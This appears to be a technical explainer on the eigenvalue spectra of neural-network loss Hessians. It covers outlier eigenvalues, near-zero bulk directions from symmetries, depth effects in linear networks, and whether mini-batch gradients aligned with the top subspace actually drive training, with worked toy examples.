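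For the two-parameter network with output ab and target 1, the gradient of the output at a = 2, b = 1 is (1, 2). The Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian therefore has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), with eigenvalues 5 and 0. The error is 1, so the residual part has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), with eigenvalues 1 and −1. The two parts add up to the Hessian from before, which has eigenvalues 5.854 and −0.854. The second eigenvalue is negative only because the network has not yet fitted its target.

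### Why there are about as many outliers as classes

In *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, Fort and Ganguli (2019) explain the outliers using only the Gauss–Newton part. Their classifiers turn C scores, called logits, into probabilities p₁, …, p_C, and train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right class. The second derivative of this loss with respect to logits k and l is p_k(1 − p_k) if k = l and −p_k p_l otherwise.

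They then measured how much the gradient of a logit varies from one training example to another. Gradients of the same logit pointed in similar directions whatever the example, and slightly more so for examples of that logit's own class. Gradients of different logits were almost perpendicular. This held for a range of architectures and datasets, at initialisation as well as after training. The gradient of logit k is therefore roughly a shared vector c_k plus a remainder that depends on the example. The shared vectors contribute

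Σ_k Σ_l M_kl c_k c_lᵀ

to the Hessian, where M_kl is the average of the second derivative above. However many parameters the network has, this matrix has at most C non-zero eigenvalues. The real limit is C − 1, because raising all the logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The remainders don't produce outliers because their curvature can spread over many more directions. Suppose there are ten classes and 5,000 examples, every probability is 0.1, and the remainders are as long as the shared vectors. The shared vectors then produce nine equal outliers. The remainders have the same total curvature, but it can spread over 45,000 directions. If it spreads evenly, each of their eigenvalues is 1/5,000 the size of an outlier.

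Fort and Ganguli treat the shared vectors, the remainders and the logits as independent random quantities. This model is enough to explain the number of outliers, but not to calculate the eigenvalues of a particular network.

Outliers can also appear when the data has no classes. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, study a ReLU network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units and three outputs, whose targets come from a network of the same architecture with random weights. Its Hessian has three more large eigenvalues than that of the same network without ReLU. A ReLU unit never outputs a negative number, so its average output is positive, and the gradient of each network output has a non-zero average over the inputs. Each of these average gradients adds one large eigenvalue, so the number added depends on the number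 of outputs. The mechanism is much the same as that of the shared vectors.

Papyan uses the labels to explain the top subspace. For each training example, Papyan computes the gradient under each wrong label, weights it by the probability the network assigns to that label, and averages the results over the example's class. This gives one vector per class, and these C vectors account for the top subspace. Liao and Kyrillidis found a simpler description. The gradients for all the labels, weighted by the network's probabilities, sum to zero, so Liao and Kyrillidis replace the wrong-label gradients with the ordinary gradient for the right label. The resulting vectors are g_c − g, the average gradient over class c minus the average over all the data, and they span C − 1 dimensions.

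They tested this on a multilayer perceptron trained on 10,000 handwritten digits and a two-layer convolutional network trained on 5,000 small photographs. In both, the span of these vectors nearly coincided with the directions in which gradients vary most between examples, and those directions nearly coincided with the span of the Hessian's top nine eigenvectors. In such networks, the top eigenvectors span the directions that separate one class's loss from another's.

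### Liu's toy network

Liu's study of a toy network uses a regression task, so classes cannot explain its results. The architecture comes from Liu's January 2026 post *Depth 1*. Each block passes N numbers through a hidden layer to produce N new numbers, then adds these to its input. This addition is called a residual connection, but it is unrelated to the residual part of the Hessian.

In the basic version, N is 10, each hidden layer has 4N = 40 units, and there are two blocks. Each block has 8N² = 800 weights, for a total of 1,600. A teacher network generates the targets, and a student network with the same architecture but different initial weights learns to reproduce them by minimizing the mean squared error.

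Liu ranked all 1,600 eigenvalues. The nine largest formed a cluster, the next nine formed another, and about 100 were clearly above zero. Liu guessed that each cluster had N − 1 eigenvalues, that about N² eigenvalues were clearly non-zero, and that there were two clusters because there were two blocks. The first two guesses held when Liu repeated the experiment with N = 15 and N = 20, but the third was wrong, because there were still two clusters with four blocks and with eight.

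The eigenvalues did grow with depth. Sharpness increased roughly in proportion to the number of blocks, and the spectra approximately lined up when Liu divided each one by the network's depth. The eight-block network has 6,400 parameters but still only about 100 clearly non-zero eigenvalues. Liu suspects from this that extra depth mainly adds small eigenvalues, while extra width adds large ones, but doesn't explain any of the counts.

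### Depth and data in linear networks

*Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) shows that sharpness can grow linearly with depth while the output stays the same, using the simplest deep network, which multiplies its input by L numbers in turn. Suppose the L numbers, the input and the target are all 1. Increasing any one of the L numbers by a small amount increases the output by the same amount. The Hessian of the loss ½(output − 1)² is then an L × L matrix of ones, and its largest eigenvalue is L. A step that increases all L numbers equally moves the output further than a step of the same length along any one of them, and the difference grows with depth.

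Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, prove a version of this for deep linear networks, which have many units per layer but no activation function. Such a network simply multiplies its input by L weight matrices. Their theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The inputs are whitened, which means uncorrelated and equally variable.
- The hidden layers are not too narrow.
- The weights start out balanced, so that every layer stretches its inputs by the same set of factors (its singular values).
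- The target mapping passes on r input directions with equal strength and ignores the others, and the initial weights line up with it.

After enough training, the non-zero eigenvalues form two clusters, with the upper eigenvalues about L times as large as the lower ones. The upper cluster has r² eigenvalues. The lower has r(d + d′ − 2r), where d is the number of inputs, d′ is the number of outputs, and d ≤ d′.

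Each eigenvalue corresponds to a pair of one input direction and one output direction. If the network already passes signals along both, changing any of the L layers can alter the link between them, and the L contributions add up. If the network discards the input direction, only the first layer can create the link, because the signal goes no further. If the network never produces the output direction, only the last layer can create the link. In a three-layer simulation with 10 inputs, 16 outputs and r = 4, Deng and colleagues found the predicted 16 eigenvalues in the upper cluster and 72 in the lower, with the upper ones about 3 times as large. The ratio also matched the depth from two to seven layers, and still did when they added a tanh activation after each layer.

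The data in this theorem is perfectly balanced, so uneven data isn't needed to produce a gap in the spectrum. It can still change the sharpness. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derive the eigenvalues of linear networks whose singular values need not be equal. They use the Gauss–Newton part only, and assume whitened inputs and balanced layers. If each input has variance s and every layer has singular values σ₁, σ₂, …, there is one eigenvalue for each pair (i, j):

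λ_ij = s (σ_i^(2L−2) + σ_i^(2L−4)σ_j² + … + σ_j^(2L−2))

The L terms come from the L layers. If the network classifies its training data perfectly, with a target of 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, the singular values depend on how common each class is. The sharpness then works out as

λ₁ = L s^(1/L) α^(1−1/L)

where α is the share of the training data in the largest class. For a four-layer network with s = 1, the sharpness is 0.71 when the largest class has 10% of the data and 2.38 when it has 50%.

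Singh and colleagues then dropped their assumptions one at a time, using 5,000 images from standard datasets. Sharpness still increased with the largest class's share when the weights started unbalanced, and it roughly followed the prediction in a tanh network. With raw images instead of whitened ones, sharpness had no consistent relationship to that share, which seriously limits the finding because few people whiten their images. The finding that sharpness increases with the largest class's share is also hard to reconcile with Cohen and colleagues' observation that easier datasets lead to lower peak sharpness, since a dataset dominated by one class should be easier to learn.

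The formula for λ₁ shows that sharpness isn't always proportional to depth. With s = 1 and α = 0.1, doubling the depth from two layers to four raises sharpness only from 0.63 to 0.71. Exact proportionality requires every σ on the strongest path to be 1, so that each layer preserves the size of the signals it passes on. Residual connections keep Liu's network fairly close to that condition, which may be why the proportionality is so clear there. For ReLU networks at random initialisation, *Maximal Initial Learning Rates in Deep ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that the expected sharpness grows at most in proportion to depth times width. This bound is consistent with Liu's result but does not imply it.

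### Why most eigenvalues are close to zero

In the network with output ab, multiplying a by 1.1 and dividing b by 1.1 leaves the output unchanged. At a = 2, b = 1, a small change of this kind moves the parameters along (2, −1), where the Gauss–Newton curvature is zero. The full Hessian has a curvature of −0.8 in that direction, all from the residual part. Once ab = 1, the full Hessian also has zero curvature along the corresponding direction, (a, −b).

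Kühn and Rosenow argue that most of the bulk consists of directions that leave the network's output unchanged. In a two-layer linear network, for example, multiplying the first layer by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse doesn't change the output. With N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs, the network has N² + NC parameters and N² independent directions of this kind. That leaves NC non-zero eigenvalues, one for each entry of the C × N matrix that the whole network computes.

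A ReLU breaks most of these symmetries only weakly. One experiment starts with a linear network and gradually reduces the slope of its activation function for negative inputs from 1 to 1 − ε, so that ε = 1 gives an ordinary ReLU. The zero eigenvalues grow in proportion to ε², because the effect of order ε cancels, and they are still small at ε = 1. In the 460-parameter network with 20 inputs and three outputs, the ReLU version has 63 large eigenvalues and 397 small ones. Twenty of the small ones stay at exactly zero, because scaling up a hidden unit's incoming weights and scaling down its outgoing weights by the same factor still leaves the network's output unchanged.

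The eigenvectors support this explanation better than the counts alone could. Nearly all of each ReLU eigenvector with a small eigenvalue lies in the subspace of the linear network's symmetries. For the leading eigenvectors, the share is far below the 87% expected by chance. The same division appears in a 410,880-parameter network trained on photographs, where the linear theory predicts 900 directions of high curvature. The boundary was blurred with the original image data, and became sharp only when the leading directions in the data were whitened.

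In the small test network, the student has the same weights as its teacher, so the errors are all zero and the residual part vanishes, but the bulk remains. The residual part therefore can't be the only source of the bulk, although earlier studies that Fort and Ganguli cite found that its spectrum resembles the bulk.

None of these theories was built for Liu's network, which has ReLU-like nonlinear blocks, residual connections and N outputs for N inputs. For a plain network with N inputs and N outputs, they give the following results.

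| Source | Setting | Prediction for N inputs and N outputs | Comparison with Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Deep linear, whitened inputs, balanced layers, equal singular values | One cluster of N², proportional to depth | Fits N² and the effect of depth, but not the two clusters |
| Singh and colleagues | Deep linear, whitened inputs, balanced layers | At most N² non-zero, spread out if the singular values differ | Fits N², and allows clusters without predicting their size |
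| Kühn and Rosenow | Two-layer ReLU, Gaussian inputs, at an exact minimum | N² large ones plus N outliers | Fits N² roughly, but has one group of N outliers instead of two of N − 1 |

All three attribute the N² to the number of entries in a linear map from N inputs to N outputs, since extra parameters only provide more ways of setting those entries. The clusters of N − 1 remain unexplained. Unequal singular values could produce something similar. If each layer of a two-layer linear network had one dominant singular value, the N² eigenvalues would split into one very large one, two groups of N − 1, and (N − 1)² smaller ones, but Liu reports no single eigenvalue above the upper cluster. Normalisation could also be the cause. The network in Liu's *Depth 1* comes in versions that normalise the signal before or after each block, which ordinarily includes subtracting the signal's mean and so removes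 one of the N dimensions. Liu does not state which version the eigenvalue study used. Repeating the study without normalisation would show whether the clusters grow to N.

### Moving the weights along an eigenvector

An eigenvector of the Hessian is a list of changes to the weights, and such a list is hard to interpret by looking at it. Liu, in *Depth 4*, the study of flat directions, plots the effect of those changes on the output instead. The networks have one input and one output, so the result is a curve:

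δf_i(x) = (f(x; θ + a v_i) − f(x; θ)) / a

Here v_i is the eigenvector and a is a small number. Liu trained two- and three-layer networks to fit either x² or the wavier sin(5x) between −1 and 1.

The leading curves were smooth and looked much the same in both kinds of network. Directions with eigenvalues close to zero produced the most rapid wiggles, and the three-layer networks had more of these. The curves also stretched across the whole range of inputs. Liu suggests that adjusting the weights to fit one extra point can therefore change the function everywhere, and that this is one reason it is hard to teach a network something new without disturbing what it already does.

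The Gauss–Newton part explains much of this. With a loss of half the squared error, and small errors, the eigenvalue is approximately

λ_i ≈ average of δf_i(x)² over the training data

A small change to the weights along a steep direction thus makes a large change to the function. Applying the same formula to two different eigenvectors shows that the average of δf_i δf_j is close to zero, so the curves are uncorrelated. A long series of uncorrelated curves on one interval has to include some that oscillate rapidly, as the harmonics of a string do. The smooth curves come first because small changes to the weights of these networks produce smooth changes to the output more easily than rapid wiggles. The lack of correlation alone would allow any order.

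The far end of the tail is harder to interpret. An average of squares is never negative, so the negative eigenvalues that Liu found there must come from the residual part. Many eigenvalues near zero are also nearly equal, so any combination of their eigenvectors is nearly an eigenvector too. The average covers only the training data, so a direction that changes the function only outside the range from −1 to 1 counts as flat.

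### Large weights and a stable subspace

The top eigenvectors overlap with the largest parameters more than chance would predict. Fernandez and colleagues compared the top k eigenvectors with the k largest parameters, using the same overlap measure as for two subspaces. In their 7,030-parameter digit classifier with k = 350, the overlap stayed well above the chance level of 0.05 throughout training. In an image classifier with more than 11 million parameters, it was up to 1,000 times the chance level.

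Even an overlap 1,000 times higher than chance is small. For k = 1,000, chance is about 0.00009, so the overlap would be 0.09, and more than nine-tenths of the top subspace would still lie outside the largest parameters. The largest weights are related to the top eigenvectors but are a poor substitute for them.

The link isn't obvious from the chain rule either. In the network with output ab, at a = 2, b = 1, the top eigenvector leans towards b, the smaller parameter, because the effect of changing b is proportional to a. It leans towards the larger weights instead if the network sums several such products and the two weights in each are similar in size. With one pair at (3, 3) and another at (0.1, 0.1), the output's gradient is (3, 3, 0.1, 0.1), so the steepest direction lies almost entirely on the large pair. Training often makes successive layers more balanced, which may partly explain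 the overlap.

Liao and Kyrillidis also use their description of the top subspace, in terms of class gradients, to explain why it can stay nearly fixed for long stretches of training. If the parameters follow the gradient continuously downhill, each class's gradient g_c changes at the rate −H_c g, where H_c is the Hessian for that class alone. Only the part of this change that points outside the subspace can tilt it, and the curvature outside is small if there is a clear gap between the outliers and the bulk. Liao and Kyrillidis prove an upper limit on the speed of the tilt, which is low when the outside part of the change is small compared with the differences between the class gradients. In the perceptron and the two-layer network, the outside part was much smaller than those differences.

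The three-layer convolutional network, whose top subspace did not settle, had no clear gap in its spectrum, and the span of its class gradients had an overlap of only about 0.6 with the Hessian's top nine eigenvectors. This network used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using statistics from each mini-batch. Batch normalisation is a likely cause, because Ghorbani and colleagues had found that large isolated eigenvalues almost disappear in networks that use it. But the network also had an extra layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch normalisation. The proof doesn't explain why the class gradients match the Hessian's top subspace, and it assumes continuous descent, whereas a run near the stability threshold takes steps that jump across the valley.

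### Are the top eigenvectors learned features?

In a trained classifier, the subspace spanned by the top eigenvectors reflects what the network has learned to some extent, since it separates the classes. The subspace is also stable, and the number of top eigenvectors is related to the number of classes. There is much less reason to read each eigenvector as a separate thing the network has learned. Although the top eigenvectors have visible effects on the network's output, they can rotate freely within the subspace when their eigenvalues are close.

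The number of outliers is not good evidence of learning. Fort and Ganguli found that the clustering that produces them was already present in untrained networks, and Kühn and Rosenow found the three extra outliers in a network with random weights and random inputs. In both cases, the network's outputs are enough to produce the outliers without any training.

Eigenvectors also depend on how the weights represent a function, not only on the function itself. A network with output ab computes the same function at (a, b) = (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1). At (1, 1), the top eigenvalue is 2 and its eigenvector has equal components along a and b. At (10, 0.1), the top eigenvalue is about 100 and its eigenvector lies almost entirely along b, but the network has not learned a different feature. Any hidden ReLU unit can be rescaled in a similar way without changing the function.

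The Hessian also averages curvature over the training examples, so a direction that changes the output slightly on all of them can rank above one that changes it a lot on a few. Suppose that one direction changes the output by 1 on 1% of the examples, and another changes it by 0.2 on all of them. With the squared-error loss, their curvatures are 0.01 and 0.04. A direction that affects only a digit classifier's ability to recognise sevens with a bar through them could therefore easily rank low. Cross-entropy distorts the ranking further by giving less weight to examples the network predicts confidently, because the weight p(1 − p) for a logit falls from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.01 at 0.99.

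It is safer to interpret the top eigenvectors as the weight changes that, on average, most alter the network's outputs from its current weights. Showing that one of them corresponds to something learned would require an intervention, such as undoing only the movement along that eigenvector since initialisation and checking whether a particular ability disappears while others survive. Repeating the test with random directions of equal length, and with directions that change the output by an equal amount, would show whether the effect is specific to that eigenvector or results from any equally large change in output.

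## Whether a gradient in the top subspace means training happens there

In 2024, Song and colleagues found that training continued as usual when they removed the part of every update that lay in the top subspace, and stalled when they kept only that part. This result counts against an argument that Gur-Ari and colleagues made in 2018. They argued that a gradient lying along the top eigenvectors suggests the network learns by moving along them, because moving the weights in those directions changes the network's outputs more than moving them equally far in most other directions.

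### The measurements of 2018

Gur-Ari and colleagues trained three networks to sort images into ten classes. The first, which had two hidden layers of 100 units, classified handwritten digits from MNIST. The other two, a small convolutional network and the much larger ResNet-18, classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They trained the two smaller networks on mini-batches of 64 images with a learning rate of 0.1.

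In all three, the alignment fraction f started small and soon rose close to 1. Before the digit classifier's first training step, the top 20 Hessian eigenvectors accounted for 20% of the gradient's squared length. After 50 steps, the top ten accounted for 93% and the next ten for 1%. The gradient stayed spread over the top ten rather than settling on any one of them.

To cover more cases cheaply, they used their proxy, the cosine between the gradient and the Hessian times the gradient. These are averages over the last 1,000 steps of training:

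| Network and task | Variation | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer, digits | None | 0.96 |
| Two hidden layers, digits | Smooth activation function | 0.96 |
| Two hidden layers, digits | Learning rate of 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Two hidden layers, digits | Mini-batches of 256 | 0.97 |
| Two hidden layers, digits | Random labels | 0.86 |
| Convolutional, photographs | Random labels | 0.86 |
| Convolutional, photographs | Adam | 0.89 |
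| Convolutional, photographs | Dropout, batch normalisation and an extra layer | 0.93 |
| Two hidden layers, noisy sine curve | Regression, mini-batches of 100 | 0.99 |

All of these values are compatible with strong alignment. The regression result is the hardest to interpret, because a single bulk eigenvector can also make the proxy close to 1. The random-label result is more informative, because a network can only memorise random labels, yet its gradient still seems to align. Alignment therefore doesn't indicate that a network is learning anything that generalises.

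The top subspace also remained stable, although individual eigenvectors within it sometimes rotated quickly. From about step 100 onwards, the span of the top ten eigenvectors overlapped substantially with the span of the top ten much later in training. The corresponding overlap for the next ten eigenvectors decayed quickly.

### From alignment to learning

The argument that learning happens in the top subspace has three premises:

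1. At each step, almost all of the gradient's squared length lies in the top subspace.
2. A step along the gradient lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², so almost all of the decrease comes from the part of the gradient in the top subspace.
3. The top subspace hardly turns, so the decreases accumulate within the same few directions.

Gur-Ari and colleagues concluded only that learning "may" happen in this small subspace. They noted that the second premise assumes a linear approximation to the loss. They had not tried training with the projected gradient, and they warned that doing so might change the spectrum or make the top subspace move.

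The argument works in their toy model, which has two clusters of points in d dimensions, one per class, and a classifier with no hidden layer and 2d weights. Suppose each cluster is shrunk to a single point, with the two points at right angles as seen from the origin. The loss then depends only on the margin at each point, which is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the other's. It therefore varies along only two directions in weight space and is exactly flat along the other 2d − 2. With d = 1,000, two directions out of 2,000 matter.

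Late in training, the loss and both non-zero eigenvalues in this model are about 1/(ηt) after t steps, so ηλ is about 1/t. By step 100 it is 0.01, far below the value of 2 at which descent becomes unstable, so the linear approximation is nearly exact. All the learning happens in the top subspace because no other direction reduces the loss. In simulations with slightly spread-out clusters, the bulk gained small non-zero eigenvalues, but the gradient still moved into the top subspace.

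When Gur-Ari and colleagues added biases to their model, the two large eigenvalues became unequal, and the gradient aligned with the eigenvector of the smaller one. They explained that a step of gradient descent multiplies the gradient's component along eigenvector i by roughly 1 − ηλ_i, so the component with the larger eigenvalue shrinks faster. Applied to the whole spectrum, the same rule would move the gradient out of the top subspace and into the bulk. They noticed this but set it aside, because the bulk of their model is exactly flat and has no gradient, and because the linear approximation might not hold for long enough. In real networks the bulk is only nearly flat, and the gradient does move into it during full-batch training at a low learning rate.

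### Projecting the updates

Song and colleagues ran the missing experiment on three small networks:

- a three-layer perceptron of width 200 with tanh units, on 5,000 handwritten digits;
- a three-layer convolutional network of width 32, on 5,000 photographs;
- a two-layer transformer with a hidden dimension of 64, on 1,000 sentences labelled as positive or negative.

All three trained on mini-batches of 50 with the squared-error loss. The learning rate was 0.01 for the perceptron and 0.001 for the others, low enough that sharpness stayed below the stability threshold.

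They tracked χ, smoothed over roughly the last ten steps, and split the run once the smoothed value passed 0.95 (an f of 0.90). One version kept only the part of each mini-batch update in the top subspace, and another kept only the part in the bulk subspace. They recomputed the top eigenvectors at every step of the first version, so the projection followed the subspace if it turned.

In "Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?", the loss stopped falling in all three networks when updates were confined to the top subspace, and over a long run it rose slowly. When updates were confined to the bulk, the loss fell as fast as in ordinary training. The paper calls the alignment "spurious" because the aligned part made up most of the gradient but did not help reduce the loss.

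Both networks still had plenty to learn at the split, which counts against the explanation that they had already learned what they could from the top subspace. At that point, the convolutional network classified about 53% of its training photographs correctly, and the transformer about 69% of its sentences. Both went on to learn more through the bulk updates.

The stall also appeared with cross-entropy loss and in two standard convolutional architectures, VGG11 and ResNet8. It appeared with momentum, with Adam, whose updates were only partly aligned to begin with, and in full-batch descent at the edge of stability. In a preliminary run on the full set of digits, accuracy on unseen images followed the same pattern as the loss, with bulk updates generalising as well as ordinary ones and top-subspace updates bringing no improvement.

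The distance the weights moved after the split helps explain the result. In ordinary training and in the bulk-only version, this distance grew quickly and at a similar rate. In the top-only version, it levelled off at a small value because the steps, though large, kept cancelling one another out.

Projecting the updates changes the course of training, as Gur-Ari and colleagues had warned. In the perceptron, top-only updates lowered the sharpness, and bulk-only updates raised it faster than ordinary training did. So the bulk-only run did not reproduce ordinary training, even though its loss was much the same. The experiment also does not test the steps before the split, which had already brought the convolutional network from chance level to 53%.

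### Switching the noise off and on

The aligned part of the gradient contributes little, and it seems to come from training on mini-batches. Song and colleagues trained the perceptron on mini-batches for 20,000 steps, then switched to the full training set at the same learning rate. χ dropped from near 1 to near 0 almost at once. When they switched from the full training set to mini-batches instead, χ rose quickly from near 0 to near 1. The loss and the top eigenvalues changed smoothly through both switches.

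Full-batch and mini-batch runs from the same starting point also stayed close together, separated by much less than the distance either had travelled. Two networks could follow nearly the same path even though one's gradient was almost wholly inside the top subspace and the other's was almost wholly outside it.

Alignment increased with the amount of noise in training. It rose as the mini-batches shrank from 1,000 images to 50, although the loss curves were similar. It also rose when Song and colleagues added random noise of equal strength in every direction to full-batch gradient descent. If alignment measured where progress came from, runs that made similar progress should not have differed so much in alignment.

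Ghorbani and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion theoretically in 2019. They showed that, for a quadratic loss, noisy updates concentrate in the top eigenspaces, and that this concentration grows with the square of the separation between eigenvalues. They saw no reason to expect updates to align with those eigenspaces without noise.

The switch is also a quick check on any run that shows high alignment. It requires only training a copy of the network from a checkpoint for a few dozen full-batch steps at the same learning rate, then measuring f again. If f collapses while the loss barely changes, mini-batch noise was producing the alignment. If f stays high, either there is still progress to make along the top eigenvectors or the run is oscillating at the edge of stability, and a plot of λ₁ against 2/η usually distinguishes the two.

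### The arithmetic of a noisy valley

Song and colleagues reproduce the effect with two parameters, and every number in their example can be worked out by hand. The loss is

L = ½(1000x² + y²)

and the learning rate is 0.0001, a twentieth of the stability limit of 0.002. Full-batch descent multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 0.9999 at each step. From x = 1, y = 1, it goes as follows:

| Step | Steep part of the gradient | Shallow part | f | Loss |
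|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.999999 | 500.5 |
| 22 | 98.5 | 0.998 | 0.9999 | 5.35 |
| 44 | 9.70 | 0.996 | 0.990 | 0.543 |
| 66 | 0.955 | 0.993 | 0.480 | 0.494 |
| 88 | 0.094 | 0.991 | 0.009 | 0.491 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.135 | 0 | 0.009 |

The two parts of the gradient become equal after about 66 steps, and the alignment disappears soon afterwards. In those first 66 steps, the loss falls by 99.9%, nearly all of it along x, so training does happen in the top subspace for a short time. For the rest of training, y shrinks slowly, halving about every 6,900 steps.

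To imitate mini-batches, Song and colleagues write L as the average of two losses, L + 100xy and L − 100xy, and pick one at random at each step. The updates become

x → 0.9x ∓ 0.01y
y → 0.9999y ∓ 0.01x

where the sign is random but the same in both lines. Each step now shrinks x by a tenth and then knocks it sideways by 0.01y. These effects balance when the average of x² satisfies

x² = 0.81x² + 0.0001y²

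which gives x² = y²/1900, so x is typically about 0.023y. That is a tiny distance from the valley floor, but the slope there is 1,000 times x, or about 23y. The shallow part of the gradient is just y. So the steep part is about 23 times as long as the shallow part, and f is about 0.998.

This alignment persists because the noise keeps renewing it. Starting from x = 0, a single noisy step moves x by 0.01y and raises f to 0.99. If the noise stops, f falls to 0.5 in about 30 full-batch steps, while y shrinks by only 0.3%. The rise and fall in f are as abrupt as those in the real networks.

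The example also makes it possible to find the premise that fails. On average, one noisy step changes the loss by these amounts:

| Contribution | Along x | Along y |
|---|---|---|
| First-order effect of the gradient | −0.0526y² | −0.0001y² |
| Curvature, acting on the gradient's part of the step | +0.0026y² | Almost 0 |
| Curvature, acting on the noise in the step | +0.0500y² | Almost 0 |

The first row is the estimate that Gur-Ari and colleagues used, and by that estimate the steep direction accounts for over 99% of the decrease. But the other two rows cancel its contribution almost completely. The remaining decrease along x is about 0.00005y² per step, and it occurs only because the noise shrinks along with y. The first-order estimate of the total decrease is about 350 times too large.

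The second premise, the linear approximation, is therefore the one that fails. The gradient is aligned with the top subspace, and that subspace is stable, since it cannot turn in this example. A single full-batch step would remove some of the displacement that noise had caused in that subspace, lowering the loss roughly as predicted. But the next noisy steps would restore the displacement, so such decreases do not accumulate.

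Restricting the updates to x keeps y fixed, so the loss hovers around 0.76y². This is the stall that Song and colleagues saw. They explain it in networks by describing the loss surface as locally a steep valley whose floor slopes gently down along the bulk. Noise keeps the network slightly up the side, where the gradient points mostly across the valley.

The toy model explains the success of the bulk-only updates less well. On a fixed quadratic, such updates freeze x at its value at the split. At a typical x, the steep direction holds about a third of the loss, so the loss could never fall below that. The real networks hit no such floor in Song and colleagues' experiments. One possible reason is that their steep directions held much less of the loss. An f of 0.9 needs x to be only 0.003y, at which the steep direction holds less than 1% of the loss. Another is that a real top subspace turns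 as the network moves, which would let bulk-only updates reduce some of the loss that had been in the steep direction.

### Which learning rates produce alignment

In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, Deng and colleagues work out in general when f rises and when it falls. They assume a fixed quadratic loss and mini-batch noise whose strength does not depend on the position. Write g_i for the gradient's component along eigenvector i, and κ_i² for the variance of the noise in that direction. After one step, the average squared component is

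(1 − ηλ_i)² g_i² + η²λ_i²κ_i²

The first term is the old gradient, shrunk by the step. The second is new gradient, created because the noise moved the parameters to a place with a different slope. f rises if these changes favour the steep directions. For one steep and one shallow direction, the turning point is at the learning rate

η* = 2(λ₁ − λ₂) / (λ₁² − λ₂² + λ₁²κ₁²/g₁² − λ₂²κ₂²/g₂²)

Alignment falls when the learning rate is below η* and rises when it is above. Without noise, η* = 2/(λ₁ + λ₂), which is just under 0.002 for the valley with eigenvalues 1,000 and 1. The learning rate of 0.0001 is well below that, so alignment falls under full-batch descent. With the noise from the example, η* drops to about 0.0000002 when the two gradient components are equal. The same learning rate is then 500 times η*, so alignment rises. As f grows, g₁ grows with it and η* rises, until it reaches 0.0001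 at an f of about 0.998 and the alignment settles.

With many directions, the theory has a lower and an upper threshold for the alignment f. Below the lower threshold, a learning rate above η* increases f. Above the upper threshold, f falls at any learning rate, because noise always leaves some gradient in the bulk. Between the two, f fluctuates. Both thresholds approach 1 as the gap between the top and bulk eigenvalues widens. When the ratio of top to bulk eigenvalues grows tenfold, the upper threshold gets about a hundred times closer to 1.

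Deng and colleagues also find when a projected step lowers the loss. For a step confined to a given subspace, the condition is

η < 2 Σ g_i² / Σ λ_i(g_i² + κ_i²)

where both sums run over that subspace's eigenvectors. In the noisy valley, the limit for steps along x is 0.0001, exactly the learning rate in use, so those steps merely break even. For steps along y, the limit is about 0.32. Any learning rate between the two limits makes top-only steps raise the loss on average and bulk-only steps lower it. This does not last for ever in their model. Its noise keeps the same strength as the loss shrinks, so bulk steps eventually stop helping too, and their explanation of the projection experiment applies only before that point.

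For a constant learning rate and a start far from the minimum, they prove that f first falls and then settles at a level set by the eigenvalues, the noise and the learning rate. In simulations with 500 dimensions, 50 of them steep, f fell and later rose at every eigenvalue ratio from 5 to 500. If the noise is equally strong in all directions and the learning rate is small, the final f is the top subspace's share of the sum of all the eigenvalues. For a classifier with ten eigenvalues of 10 and 89,600 of 0.01, that is 0.10. If the noise variance is instead proportional to each eigenvalue, their formula gives the top subspace's share of the sum of squared eigenvalues, which is 0.99 for the same classifier. This equals the stricter baseline for f, so noise that is stronger in steep directions can bring f to this baseline without any learning.

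The proofs let the number of steep directions grow in proportion to the number of parameters. But a ten-class network has about ten steep directions regardless of its size, so the theorems describe such networks only loosely.

The noise-free threshold also appears in a theorem about how gradient descent approaches a minimum. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Direction of Gradient Descent*, consider a minimum where every eigenvalue is positive and both the largest and the smallest are unique. They prove that, from almost every starting point that leads to the minimum, descent ends in one of two ways:

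- If η is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), the parameters approach along a fixed direction, the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.
- If η is between that value and 2/λ_max, they jump from side to side along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

This happens because the component along the direction with the multiplier closest to 1 in size shrinks most slowly. With eigenvalues 1 and 4, the boundary is at η = 0.4 and the stability limit is at η = 0.5. At η = 0.1, the multipliers are 0.9 and 0.6, so the component along the shallow direction lasts longest. At η = 0.42, they are 0.58 and −0.68, so the component along the steep direction lasts longest. The proof shows that higher-order terms in the loss do not change this near the minimum.

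On a badly conditioned loss, noise-free gradient descent rarely ends up moving along the steepest direction. With eigenvalues 1,000 and 1, it does so only when the learning rate is in the top tenth of a percent of the stable range. At lower learning rates it ends up moving along the shallowest direction, which agrees with the near-zero χ that Song and colleagues measured in full-batch training at low learning rates.

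Bégout, Bolte and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient extremals, talwegs, valleys, and directional alignment for generic gradient descent*, describe the same behaviour geometrically. They define a talweg, the line along the bottom of a valley, as the set of points where the slope is gentler than at neighbouring points of the same height. They prove that close to a minimum the talweg follows the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and gradient descent typically ends up aligned with this direction. They add that when the smallest eigenvalue is much smaller than the others, the valley's curved shape can slow the alignment.

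That qualification matters because the smallest eigenvalues of neural networks are often zero, and neither theorem strictly covers such a minimum. Chen and colleagues tested a convolutional network on photographs and found that successive updates became nearly parallel as the loss settled, both with Adam and with SGD plus momentum. However, momentum carries part of each update into the next, which by itself makes successive updates more parallel. The cosine between updates also does not show which eigenvector they follow.

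### Two opposite ways to speed up training

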